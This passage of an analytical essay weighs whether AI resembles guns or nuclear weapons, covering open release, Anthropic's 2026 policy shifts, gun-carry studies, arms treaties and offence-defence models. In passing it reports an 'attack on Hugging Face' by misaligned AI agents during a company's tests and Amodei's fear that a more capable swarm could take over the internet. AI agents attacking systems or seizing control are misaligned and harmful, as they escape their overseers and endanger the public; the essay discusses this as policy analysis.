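He also says that nobody can stop models from spreading, which seems to contradict this. He reconciles the two by arguing that restrictions would leave powerful AI with the rich and the unscrupulous and keep it from everybody else. In 2023 he estimated that training a leading model cost about $100 million, which large companies and most governments could afford, and that thieves could take one for less. His remedy, open release, would also give powerful AI to malicious actors, but he counts on far more people using it to protect others.

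A well-intentioned developer could also gain power without people's consent. Human rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, bargain or rebel. AI systems that faithfully served one company would remove that check and spread the company's values to billions of people who had no say in them. Some people would oppose even generous values, because they sincerely believe that abolishing work or death would be wrong. A government that expected a foreign company's AI to dominate it might regard the project as aggression and attack the data centres first, so successful alignment could fail to prevent a war or even provoke one.

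But industrialisation also transformed the lives of people who never agreed to it, and few people today would want to undo it. If AI improves gradually and several companies sell it, customers can leave a supplier whose AI serves only its maker. The argument about aggression is strong only if one developer could pull far ahead before others could respond.

Amodei accepts part of this criticism. His January essay, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026), calls for "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone", even while the world empowers "good" actors to keep "bad" ones in check.

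### The case for careful builders

Developers who worry about AI and build it anyway say that if they abstained, people who worry less would build it instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's course as a middle way. He says that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or put AI in the hands of authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless.

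Amodei's fullest statement came in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that developers can change the chance that AI development ends in disaster. The risk depends on how carefully they train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also claims that a successful careful company induces others to behave better, which he calls a "race to the top", but he does not claim that Anthropic must finish first. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few of these messages, he says, the other companies take much more interest in the practice.

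If Amodei is right, safety attracts staff and some customers, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that it only slows a developer down. He thinks Anthropic can in this way make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. That is the right standard, but nobody can observe the world without Anthropic. He also concedes the main difficulty, which is that a leader does more to raise other developers' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

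The blogger Zvi takes up that concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that a company racing towards superintelligence in order to lead a "race to the top" on safety pushes its rivals to compete on both. If even the best current safety practice is far from good enough, as he believes, this is a bad trade. He adds that Amodei admits the method also works from second place, though less powerfully. A careful company might therefore have much of the same good influence while doing less to speed up AI development.

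### Two tests in 2026

Anthropic's policy change of 24 February 2026 tested the case for careful builders. The original scaling policy of 2023 tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its requirement that the company "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The new, third version dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also sets nonbinding public goals and promises risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

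Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. On biology, for instance, its models passed most quick tests, which ruled out a confident claim that the risk was low but did not show that it was high.
- The government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so little help was coming from regulation.
- One company might find the safeguards for the most capable models impossible to build alone.

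Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum apparently by an Anthropic employee, replied that the policy had always allowed revision if other developers made no similar commitments. It accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, answered that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

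The episode weakens the case of anyone who supported Anthropic because of the promise. It is also roughly what the racing model predicts, since a team has little reason to keep a precaution that its rivals don't take. But Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the filters against chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in May 2025. It says the old policy pushed it to build those filters.

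The second test came in September, when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, including at Anthropic, and progress had sped up drastically since the summer. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a swarm of agents that was equally misaligned but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. He wrote that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access.

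The response gives some support to the idea that a leading developer can get others to improve their safety practices. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk backed the call but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a company's own tests. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

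In November Anthropic went further on its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it delayed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve alignment and better protect its weights, and would wait longer if the improvements were not ready. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. It was also testing a 14-day wait before using a new leading model to improve the next one. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

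Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model without being obliged to. Competition had evidently left it some freedom to be careful, and in the racing model a leader with a comfortable lead has room to be careful. But Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and considers self-regulation insufficient because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Karpf objects that so much should not depend on one chief executive, even if his concern is genuine.

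People who helped Anthropic over the years can cite the call for restraint as a benefit of their help, but they also helped create the pace that Amodei now considers too fast.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that even a donor who pays only for safety work can make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will let her climb high enough for the fall to kill her, so a kind bystander should refuse.

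For AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. By a failure the authors mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety work raises the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

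If all four premises are true, nobody should do safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask which one to give up.

The reply to optimists, who deny that failure is certain, is that safety depends on fallible people and institutions, and that it needs precision, which destruction does not. That precision can be hard to achieve, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Using AI to improve safety doesn't rule out failure either, because even if protection usually keeps up with danger, one brief lapse may be enough, and later lapses do more damage.

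Suppose that without safety work, a failure that does 1 unit of harm and ends AI development is certain, while with safety work, the only possible failure comes later and does 100 units of harm. If we ignore the benefits of AI, the safety work reduces expected harm only if it brings the chance of the later failure below 1%. Safety work could therefore increase expected harm even if the later failure is unlikely.

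The argument works only if the early failure stops AI from becoming more dangerous. If development continues after a small disaster, the large one can still happen, and withholding safety work has only added to the harm. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, but we should obviously still save it. They reply that losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself, and that AI which seems safe will attract money and reach a dangerous level sooner. Both effects are possible, but people can sometimes learn from incidents much smaller than a disaster. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it was far too small to count as a failure by their definition, but it still led OpenAI to delay its largest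 training run.

The paper also concedes that some help is less like chalk and more like handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. Monitoring that catches a misbehaving agent early is one example of such help. Work that mainly makes a model reliable enough to sell is closer to chalk, even when a safety team does it.

### Using a model and advancing the frontier

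The climbing argument applies to people who make the most advanced AI more capable, which a terrorist with a downloaded model rarely does. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that people can use an open model "but not improve upon it". He means that they can't advance the frontier, since anyone can retrain a downloaded model for a particular purpose. Howard had expected volunteers to train powerful models together by pooling the chips in their gaming computers, but Alexander thinks the need for computing power has kept frontier development at large companies.

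If he is right, the two kinds of help do different damage. Giving a malicious group a model lets it do more with capabilities that already exist. Helping a leading developer can lead to new capabilities sooner, and some of them will later reach malicious groups through open models, theft or distillation. Such help also brings forward the systems that people may be unable to control. A hostile state with its own data centres and researchers is the important exception, because it could both use a stolen model against its enemies and build on it.

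## How far is AI like guns and other controlled weapons?

Someone who steals a model's weights, unlike someone who steals a rifle, leaves the owner with a copy and can then make as many more as he likes. The record of weapons control is a guide to AI only where such differences don't matter, so the table compares AI with three kinds of weapon or weapon material and with open-source software, which governments mostly leave alone.

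| | Cost of another copy | Peaceful uses | Harm one user can do | Tracing and recall | Does having it protect against others who have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | A few hundred dollars | Hunting, sport | Usually a few deaths, at worst dozens | Serial numbers help with tracing; recall is rare | Sometimes, by threat or by shooting back |
| Nuclear material | Very high, and needs a large plant | Electricity, medicine, research | A city, if the user can build a bomb | Inspectors can account for much of it | Only by deterrence, and mainly between states |
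| Shoulder-fired missiles | High, and needs an arms factory | Almost none | An airliner full of people | Serial numbers help; buy-backs recover some | No |
| Open-source software | Almost nothing | Nearly everything people do with computers | Usually little, occasionally damage to many systems | No recall | Often, since one fix can protect every user |
| Open-weight AI | Almost nothing to copy, more to run | As wide as software | Disputed, and rising with capability | No recall, and the developer can't see its use | Often for software, much less for biological weapons |
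| Closed AI | Customers buy access and get no copy | As wide as software | As above, less whatever the safeguards stop | The developer can monitor use and cut it off, unless someone steals the weights | As above, for defenders who have access |

Guns fit the first two premises of the argument well, since some people want to kill and guns make killing easier. They fit the fourth premise, that withholding works, poorly in a country like the United States, where a buyer refused by one shop can often find another seller. The security writer Daniel Miessler (2026), in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, still thinks withholding is worthwhile. Handguns and fentanyl are available worldwide, but grocers don't stock them in the convenience aisle, because people want some friction between a violent impulse and the act. He wants the popular AI models, including open ones, to refuse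 to help with violence, and he accepts that other models will help. Such friction should stop an impulsive person more often than a group prepared to plan for months.

Nuclear material gives the fourth premise its best support, because a group without it can't build a nuclear bomb however much it knows. But AI supplies knowledge and skill, which people can copy, unlike uranium. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei quotes a warning that the computer scientist Bill Joy gave 25 years earlier. Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, while the technologies of the new century would put mass destruction within reach of small groups without large facilities or rare materials.

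Shoulder-fired missiles fit the plain slogan best. They have almost no peaceful use, and owning one doesn't make an airline passenger any safer. They are also hard to recover once delivered, even though nobody can duplicate them. The United States gave Stinger missiles to Afghan fighters in the 1980s for use against Soviet aircraft, and in the 1990s it was still trying to buy back the ones they hadn't fired. The comparison supports the second and third premises and weakens none of them. But missiles are also the least like AI of these weapons, because refusing to sell them doesn't deprive hospitals or students of anything useful.

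Open-source software weakens three of the premises, because attackers gain little new from it, defenders use it too, and anyone can get it elsewhere. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has compared open models to open-source software to argue that they will be safer than closed ones. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) accept that outsiders will find faults in a model, but deny that they can repair it as they would a program. Someone who finds a fault in an open program can read the code, write a repair and send it to the maintainers. Someone who has only a model's weights often can't tell where a fault came from, and can't rebuild the model without the training data. The comparison is even weaker for misuse, because when they wrote, a determined person could strip the safeguards from an open model for less than $200. They add that the missing training data may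 slightly reduce the danger, because it also makes the model harder for malicious people to develop further.

People who compare AI with guns and people who compare it with bombs are mostly disagreeing about the harm one user can do. If defenders stop 99 out of 100 attackers, the last one might kill ten people with a gun or a million with a disease. Amodei expects AI to enable some people who could only carry out the shooting to release the disease. He writes that a disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but can't make a plague, and that the sort of person who could make one usually has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. He fears that AI will give this ability to loners who don't have those reasons for restraint.

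### What happens when more people carry guns

In 2015, Altman answered the question about Dr. Evil by saying that if everybody had AI, the good majority would restrain the few bad people. Americans have argued for decades over the same claim about guns, and economists have tested it.

The tests concern right-to-carry laws, under which a state must give a concealed-handgun permit to anyone who meets some basic conditions, or requires no permit at all. According to the Manhattan Institute, only five states had a right to carry at the start of the 1980s. The others changed their laws in different years, so researchers can compare crime in states that had changed with those that had not.

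Lott and Mustard (1997), in *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns*, made the comparison with county data from 1977 to 1992. They concluded that right-to-carry laws deterred violent crime and caused no extra accidental deaths. They estimated that if the remaining states had passed such laws in 1992, the country would have avoided about 1,500 murders, more than 4,000 rapes, 11,000 robberies and 60,000 serious assaults a year. Some criminals turned to property crimes in which they didn't expect to meet a victim. In terms of the formula from the beginning, they found that d was greater than 1, meaning that arming the public prevented more harm than it added.

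In 2004 a panel of the US National Research Council reviewed this work and could not confirm it. According to *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (Donohue, Aneja and Weber, 2017), violent crime in the states was higher relative to the national pattern after they passed the laws, but the estimated effect depended so heavily on the choice of statistical model that the panel could not tell what the laws had caused. One member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, dissented and thought the evidence did show a fall in murders.

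Donohue and his colleagues then analyzed data through 2014 with two methods. Their regression, which compares changes within states over time, estimated that violent crime rose by about 9%. Their other method, synthetic control, compares each state that passed a law with a weighted mixture of states without one. The weights are chosen so that the mixture's crime matches the real state's before the change, and any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. In both the 2018 version and the one published in 2019, violent crime ten years after a law passed was 13–15% higher than in the weighted mixtures.

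Moody and Marvell (2019), in *Do Right to Carry Laws Increase Violent Crime?*, called these results "fragile and most likely incorrect". They objected to the use of synthetic controls and to giving populous states more weight in the regressions. Moody has since worked with Lott on another paper, which looks at the number of permit holders and disputes that the laws raise violent crime indirectly, through stolen guns or less effective policing. NRA-ILA (2024), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, welcomed the paper.

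Most reviewers now side with Donohue. In January, RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review of American gun laws, which covers 207 studies of 18 kinds of policy. We Are The Mighty reports that RAND found "supportive evidence", its highest rating, that laws requiring states to issue permits increase homicides and violent crime. Rosanna Smart, who leads the work, told Governing that this rating requires a relatively large number of studies with consistent and precise findings. The Trace (2024) notes that RAND marks most effects "inconclusive".

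Newer evidence on laws that require no permit supports the same conclusion. In *Guns in Public*, Susan Parker describes her July 2026 study of eleven states that dropped the requirement between 2015 and 2019. She compared monthly reports from police agencies in those states with reports from agencies elsewhere. In the year after a law passed, violent crime rose by about 7% and assaults with firearms by about 12%. Assaults with other weapons didn't change significantly, which makes a general rise in violence a less likely explanation. The eleven states were less urban than average, and she followed them for only a year.

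The best current evidence is that letting more of the public carry guns makes society somewhat more violent, even though most people who choose to carry are law-abiding. That counts against Altman's answer, at least as a general rule, because a technology can be dangerous even when most of its users are decent, if those users also lose their tempers, make mistakes or leave it where thieves can find it.

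The result applies to AI only loosely. A gun protects its owner by frightening or wounding an attacker, and it can't stop a bullet already fired. An AI model can find a flaw in a bank's software and help repair it before an attack, so defenders might do better with AI than with guns. They might also do worse, since a pathogen can't be deterred. The studies measured the marginal risk of more people carrying guns in a country that already had a great many, so they can't show what happens when a society first gets a weapon.

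### Weapons that changed hands

Carry laws concern arming the general public, so the war against Islamic State, the group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, is better evidence about arming a recipient the supplier has chosen and trusts.

Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces illicit weapons, published *Weapons of the Islamic State* in December 2017. Between July 2014 and November 2017, its investigators went to the front lines and documented more than 40,000 items that Islamic State's opponents had recovered from the group. They recorded serial numbers and factory marks, and asked manufacturers and governments where each consignment had gone. Islamic State had captured many weapons from the Iraqi and Syrian armies, but it had also obtained arms that the United States and Saudi Arabia had bought in eastern Europe, apparently for Syrian opposition groups. Conflict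 Armament Research concluded that such supplies gave Islamic State far more weapons than it could have captured in battle. Within two months, one anti-tank missile went from a factory in the European Union to the United States, then to a group fighting in Syria, and then to Islamic State in Iraq.

The investigators could examine only weapons that Islamic State's opponents had recovered in places the investigators could reach, so their sample doesn't show what share of the group's arsenal had been diverted. It does show that diversion happened quickly and on a large scale. Nobody in Washington meant to arm Islamic State, but the recipients that suppliers chose as acceptable lost the weapons, sold them or changed sides.

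For AI, this evidence applies to helping a developer as much as to supplying a terrorist, because a developer with poor security can also let its weights reach people it would never choose to supply. Such a leak would be harder to trace than a diverted missile, since copied weights have no serial numbers. An investigator might recognise which model a file came from but would have little evidence of who had passed it on. However, the developer of a closed model can let customers use it without handing it over, which an arms exporter cannot do with a weapon.

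### Treaties that follow the recipient

The Arms Trade Treaty, which came into force in December 2014, is the main international agreement on the sale of conventional weapons, from small arms and shoulder-fired missiles to battle tanks. Three of its articles set out what an exporting country must do.

- Article 6 forbids a transfer if the exporting country knows, when it authorises the sale, that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes.
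- Article 7 covers sales that Article 6 does not forbid. The exporter must assess the risk that the arms will contribute to serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. If an "overriding risk" remains after it has considered ways to reduce the danger, it must refuse.
- Article 11 requires countries to take measures against diversion, which may include refusing the sale.

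In April 2004, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which forbids every member state to help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also make it a crime for such groups to seek these weapons, and must guard the relevant materials and control their export.

Economists can't easily study either measure the way they studied carry laws. The resolution bound all countries at once, so there are no unbound countries to compare them with, and the countries that chose to join the treaty probably already differed from those that didn't. Terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction were already rare before 2004 and have stayed rare since. The diverted anti-tank missile shows one limit of the treaty. By the time of the sale, the treaty bound nearly every country in the European Union, but the United States had signed without ratifying, and the exporter's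 assessment offered little protection once the buyer passed the missile on.

Articles 6 and 7 would transfer fairly well to the sale of an AI service, because a company can find out something about a customer. They don't fit open release at all, because they depend on the exporter asking what the recipient will do with the goods, and someone who publishes weights has no particular recipient. The Security Council's approach fits a little better, because it singles out the most destructive weapons and denies them to every non-state group, whatever that group's intentions.

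### Chips as uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply these controls to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They recommend one policy for rival great powers and another for "rogue actors", their term for terrorist groups and small pariah states.

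A great power has cities and data centres to lose, so others can deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that any state racing for a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this threat could hold each side back much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does. Terrorists are less predictable, so they propose limiting what terrorists can do, following the example of nuclear, chemical and biological nonproliferation. This would involve tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights, and building safeguards into the models the public uses. They want to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

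Advanced AI does resemble uranium in some ways. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, officials can count the chips because they are physical objects, and models trained with more computing power are generally more capable. But these facts mostly apply to making a model, and a group that downloads one doesn't need the chips that trained it. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore use a second comparison for model weights, the "cookbook" for a biological weapon. An open model seems more like the cookbook, because authorities can recover stolen uranium but not a published recipe.

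Hendrycks and colleagues think that publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to make a biological weapon. They also argue that keeping a superpower's spies out could take years and would force American companies to remove many of their best researchers, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most of these companies. They would accept the risk of theft by a superpower and concentrate on terrorists and on staff who might leak weights out of conviction. Although terrorists and rival superpowers both count as "malicious actors", Hendrycks and colleagues treat the difference between them as more important than their shared hostility.

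Hendrycks and colleagues also offer a rule for when to spread a technology that has both civilian and military uses. If it helps defenders more than attackers, it should be spread widely. If it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe, it should be restricted. If it helps attackers more but can do only local harm, the matter is open to debate. Guns would probably fall in this last group, which may explain why countries regulate them so differently. The rule is sensible, but the hard part is judging which side a technology helps more. That has to be decided case by case, because one AI model can help defenders in one field and attackers in another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this for software. A browser such as Chrome gets frequent updates and can withstand attack fairly well, while power and water systems may run for decades on software that nobody can safely stop to repair.

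They credit export controls with helping to make catastrophes with such weapons rare. That is plausible, but they don't estimate how much of the rarity is due to controls rather than to the difficulty of building the weapons or the small number of people who want to build them.

Nuclear history, unlike the history of guns, also contains a warning for well-intentioned developers. Scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the physicist Arthur Compton told Robert Oppenheimer that a risk above three in a million would be too high, and that the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. They want AI developers to work to a similar standard, and fear that competing governments might instead accept a risk of more than 10%. The makers of the bomb were trying to protect their own side,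 but their good intentions would not have prevented a disaster if the calculations had been wrong.

### Nuclear weapons for North Korea

The best-known recent version of the nuclear comparison is about chips, though people sometimes repeat it as if it were about AI models. At Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei criticised the American government's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) printed a fuller version, which includes a joke about Boeing having made the casings.

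Amodei repeated the comparison in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) dates to 26 January. Supporters of the sales say that America wins if the world runs on American technology. Amodei answers that this is like selling North Korea the bomb and boasting that an American company built the missile casings. He uses the joke to argue that profit and prestige don't make up for selling a buyer the means to threaten the seller.

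The comparison answers one argument for the sales well, but it doesn't describe Nvidia's product well. A chip is closer to enrichment equipment than to a finished warhead, and most of its uses are civilian. China also differs from North Korea in that it has leading AI companies of its own, and it has already learned to live with deterrence as a nuclear power. Amodei's main argument against the sales is about timing. He says China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and he expects the most important period of AI development to fall within those years. If he is wrong about either, the sales give away much less than the comparison implies.

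Amodei also has interests on both sides. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, who would benefit from the chips. But eWeek points out that Nvidia and Microsoft had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, so he was criticising one of Anthropic's backers.

The slogan about guns and terrorists covers only part of what Amodei fears. He writes in the essay that people should worry "likely substantially more" about the use of AI to seize power than about destruction by individuals and small groups. His main concern is the Chinese Communist Party, and he also lists AI companies, with some awkwardness.

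### The gun-rights case for dispersed AI

Some supporters of gun rights agree that AI resembles a gun but conclude that it should be widely available. In *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* (American Thinker, September 2023), Dylan Dean says few people want everyone to have nuclear weapons because neither side can survive an exchange, so safety depends on a small number of rational owners. He argues that guns are different because an armed bystander or police officer can stop a mass shooter. He expects tyranny if only the state has guns and plunder if only criminals do. He therefore wants AI spread as widely as possible through open models.

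Dean's comparison with lawyers is better. The American constitution guarantees a defendant a lawyer because someone who knows no law has little defense against a prosecutor. A capable AI might likewise help an ordinary person deal on more equal terms with a company or a swindler who has one. The comparison is persuasive where two sides argue or bargain and each can respond to the other. It doesn't work for a biological attack, because the victim's AI has no chance to respond before he falls ill.

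Open Source Defense, a gun-rights group, makes a more political case in its newsletter *OSD 384*. The group admits that AI is dangerous but denies that this is a reason to regulate it. American defenders of free technology usually appeal to the First Amendment, which protects speech. Open Source Defense prefers the Second, which protects the right to bear arms, because it reads that amendment as a decision to spread dangerous technology widely and trust the good results to outweigh the bad. It expects government control of leading AI models to destroy more freedom than any gun law has.

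The research on carrying guns undermines Dean's claim that widespread guns make a society safer from crime. It doesn't settle the claim, which he and the newsletter both make, that an armed public keeps its government in check, because none of these studies measured tyranny. Someone could accept a 14% rise in violent crime in exchange for liberty, and some Americans do. A state that relaxes its gun laws mostly endangers its own residents. With AI the harm might be far greater, and it would also fall on people in other countries, because anyone in the world can download a model that one company publishes.

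### Controlling a general technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject weapons as a model for AI policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Both took decades to change society, and people kept them under control without restricting them to a few owners.

Two of their arguments apply directly to the fourth premise. First, nonproliferation works only if everybody who could build or release a dangerous model holds back, and the number of such people grows as the cost of building a given capability falls. Second, a policy that relies on a few trusted companies fails badly if one of them makes a mistake, because nobody else has prepared. They would rather build resilience, which means assuming that malicious people will have AI and preparing society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm.

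They also doubt that a model can reliably recognise misuse. A personnel department and a fraudster might use the same words to request a persuasive email to a company's staff. The filter on the company's mail server has more information, such as where the message came from and where its links lead. They would therefore put most defences there, near the point of attack. The seller of a shoulder-fired missile doesn't have this problem, because the missile's purpose is clear without context.

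This argument is strong for fraud and much ordinary hacking, where the defences exist and a failure is survivable. It is weaker for biological weapons. The equivalent of the mail filter there is screening orders for synthetic DNA, and Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The United States does not require suppliers to screen their orders. Until it does, the AI's refusal may be one of the few obstacles an attacker faces.

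## Would defenders with the same AI cancel out the attackers?

Narayanan and Kapoor propose preparing society for attackers who have AI. This works only if defenders can keep up, which depends on the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attack and defence. If attacking is far easier than defending, the decent majority that reassured Altman in 2015 doesn't help much.

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an invader must spend $3 million to beat an army that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 and defence has the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, extend the idea to other kinds of attack.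 They point out that a balance holds only for a particular form of conflict between particular opponents, so AI could favour the people defending a bank's software while also favouring people who want to spread a disease. They also show that the balance can shift when both sides do more of what they already do.

### When both sides get better at finding flaws

One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users don't. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each searching at random, and the defender closes every flaw it finds. On average the attacker can still use

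A × (1 − D/N)

flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and before AI each side finds 10. The defender will on average have found one of the attacker's ten, which leaves nine. If AI now lets each side find 50, the defender closes half of the attacker's 50 and leaves 25. At 90 each, the attacker has nine again, and at 100 each it has none.

In this example, giving both sides the same AI at first nearly triples the number of flaws the attacker can use. The defender is back where it started only when each side can find 90 flaws in 100, and is better off only beyond that. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where growing investment favours attack at first and defence later. The invader can choose among the gaps in a border until the defending army is large enough to guard all of it. In 1940 Germany exploited the gap that France's fortifications, the Maginot Line,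 left along the Belgian border.

In the software model, the two sides' discoveries overlap only by chance, but automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. If attacker and defender use the same AI and find exactly the same 50 flaws, the attacker can use none of them. That is a good reason to want defenders to have the same AI as the attackers, or one very like it. The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers add all the time, and the work of writing repairs and getting people to install them once flaws are found. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, but expected it to favour defence in the long run if the tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

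Some contests never reach the stage that favours defence. Suppose an attacker fires 10 missiles at a ship, and the ship sends two interceptors against each, every one with a 50% chance of hitting. On average, 2.5 missiles get through. With 100 missiles and 200 interceptors, the average rises to 25. To stop that number from growing, the ship would need so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way. Defence wins in the end only if it can cover every point of attack and covering a point stops the attack there.

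Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later work, but a new disease seems to meet neither condition for a long time. Until there is a vaccine or treatment, defenders can do little to protect any one person except keep them away from infected people. After that, defenders still have to get it to billions of people.

### How quickly a fix reaches everyone

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research that people could misuse helps defenders more than attackers. Publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Those who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Publishing a model's weights is especially useful to people who couldn't afford to train the model. Publication helps defenders if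 it brings more people to work on a solution, an effective solution is possible, and people will adopt it at a reasonable cost.

Software does well on all of these. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers around the world download it automatically. If the flaw is in a website, the owner can fix it for every visitor at once. Attackers might well have found the flaw without help, so publishing it gives them less than it would in other fields.

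Defenders do worse with door locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and change the locks by hand in every building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but in computer security, his own field, people expect to publish such findings.

For some viruses there is no good remedy at all. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV, so research that helped someone make a virus of that kind would give defenders little to work with. Nuclear weapons are a similar case. If scientists had published methods for enriching uranium in the 1960s, they would have helped India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities, but the plans for a centrifuge don't help anybody build a better bunker. (The paper notes that the bombs might still deter an attack.)

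Shevlane and Dafoe worried that AI researchers had adopted the habits of computer security without checking that they suited AI. A team at the University of Washington had built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and published it, reasoning that defenders need to study an attack. But much misuse of AI exploits the way people live together, which nobody can patch. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The "flaw" they exploited was that people recognise one another by voice, and a program that caught the fakes might have had to monitor everyone's calls. Grover's makers also found a limit to detection, because once they had filtered out the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

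They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They were writing about text generators and faked voices. Since then AI has become good at finding flaws in software, and that part of the problem does resemble computer security. For hacking, the case for wide publication is therefore stronger now than in 2020, at least where people keep their software up to date.

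Biology has not changed in the same way. AI may help design a vaccine, but people must still test it, manufacture it and give it to patients, and they can't copy it like a file. The more promising defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching for unusual illness, come before an outbreak or at its very start. Most of them don't depend on giving the public a model as capable as the attacker's. For example, a laboratory can protect everyone by refusing a suspicious order, whichever AI the customer used.

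### When one success is enough

A defender can lose a few contests over software and recover. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considers technologies for which a handful of losses would be too many. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back once we have drawn it, and he thinks we have avoided a black one so far by luck.

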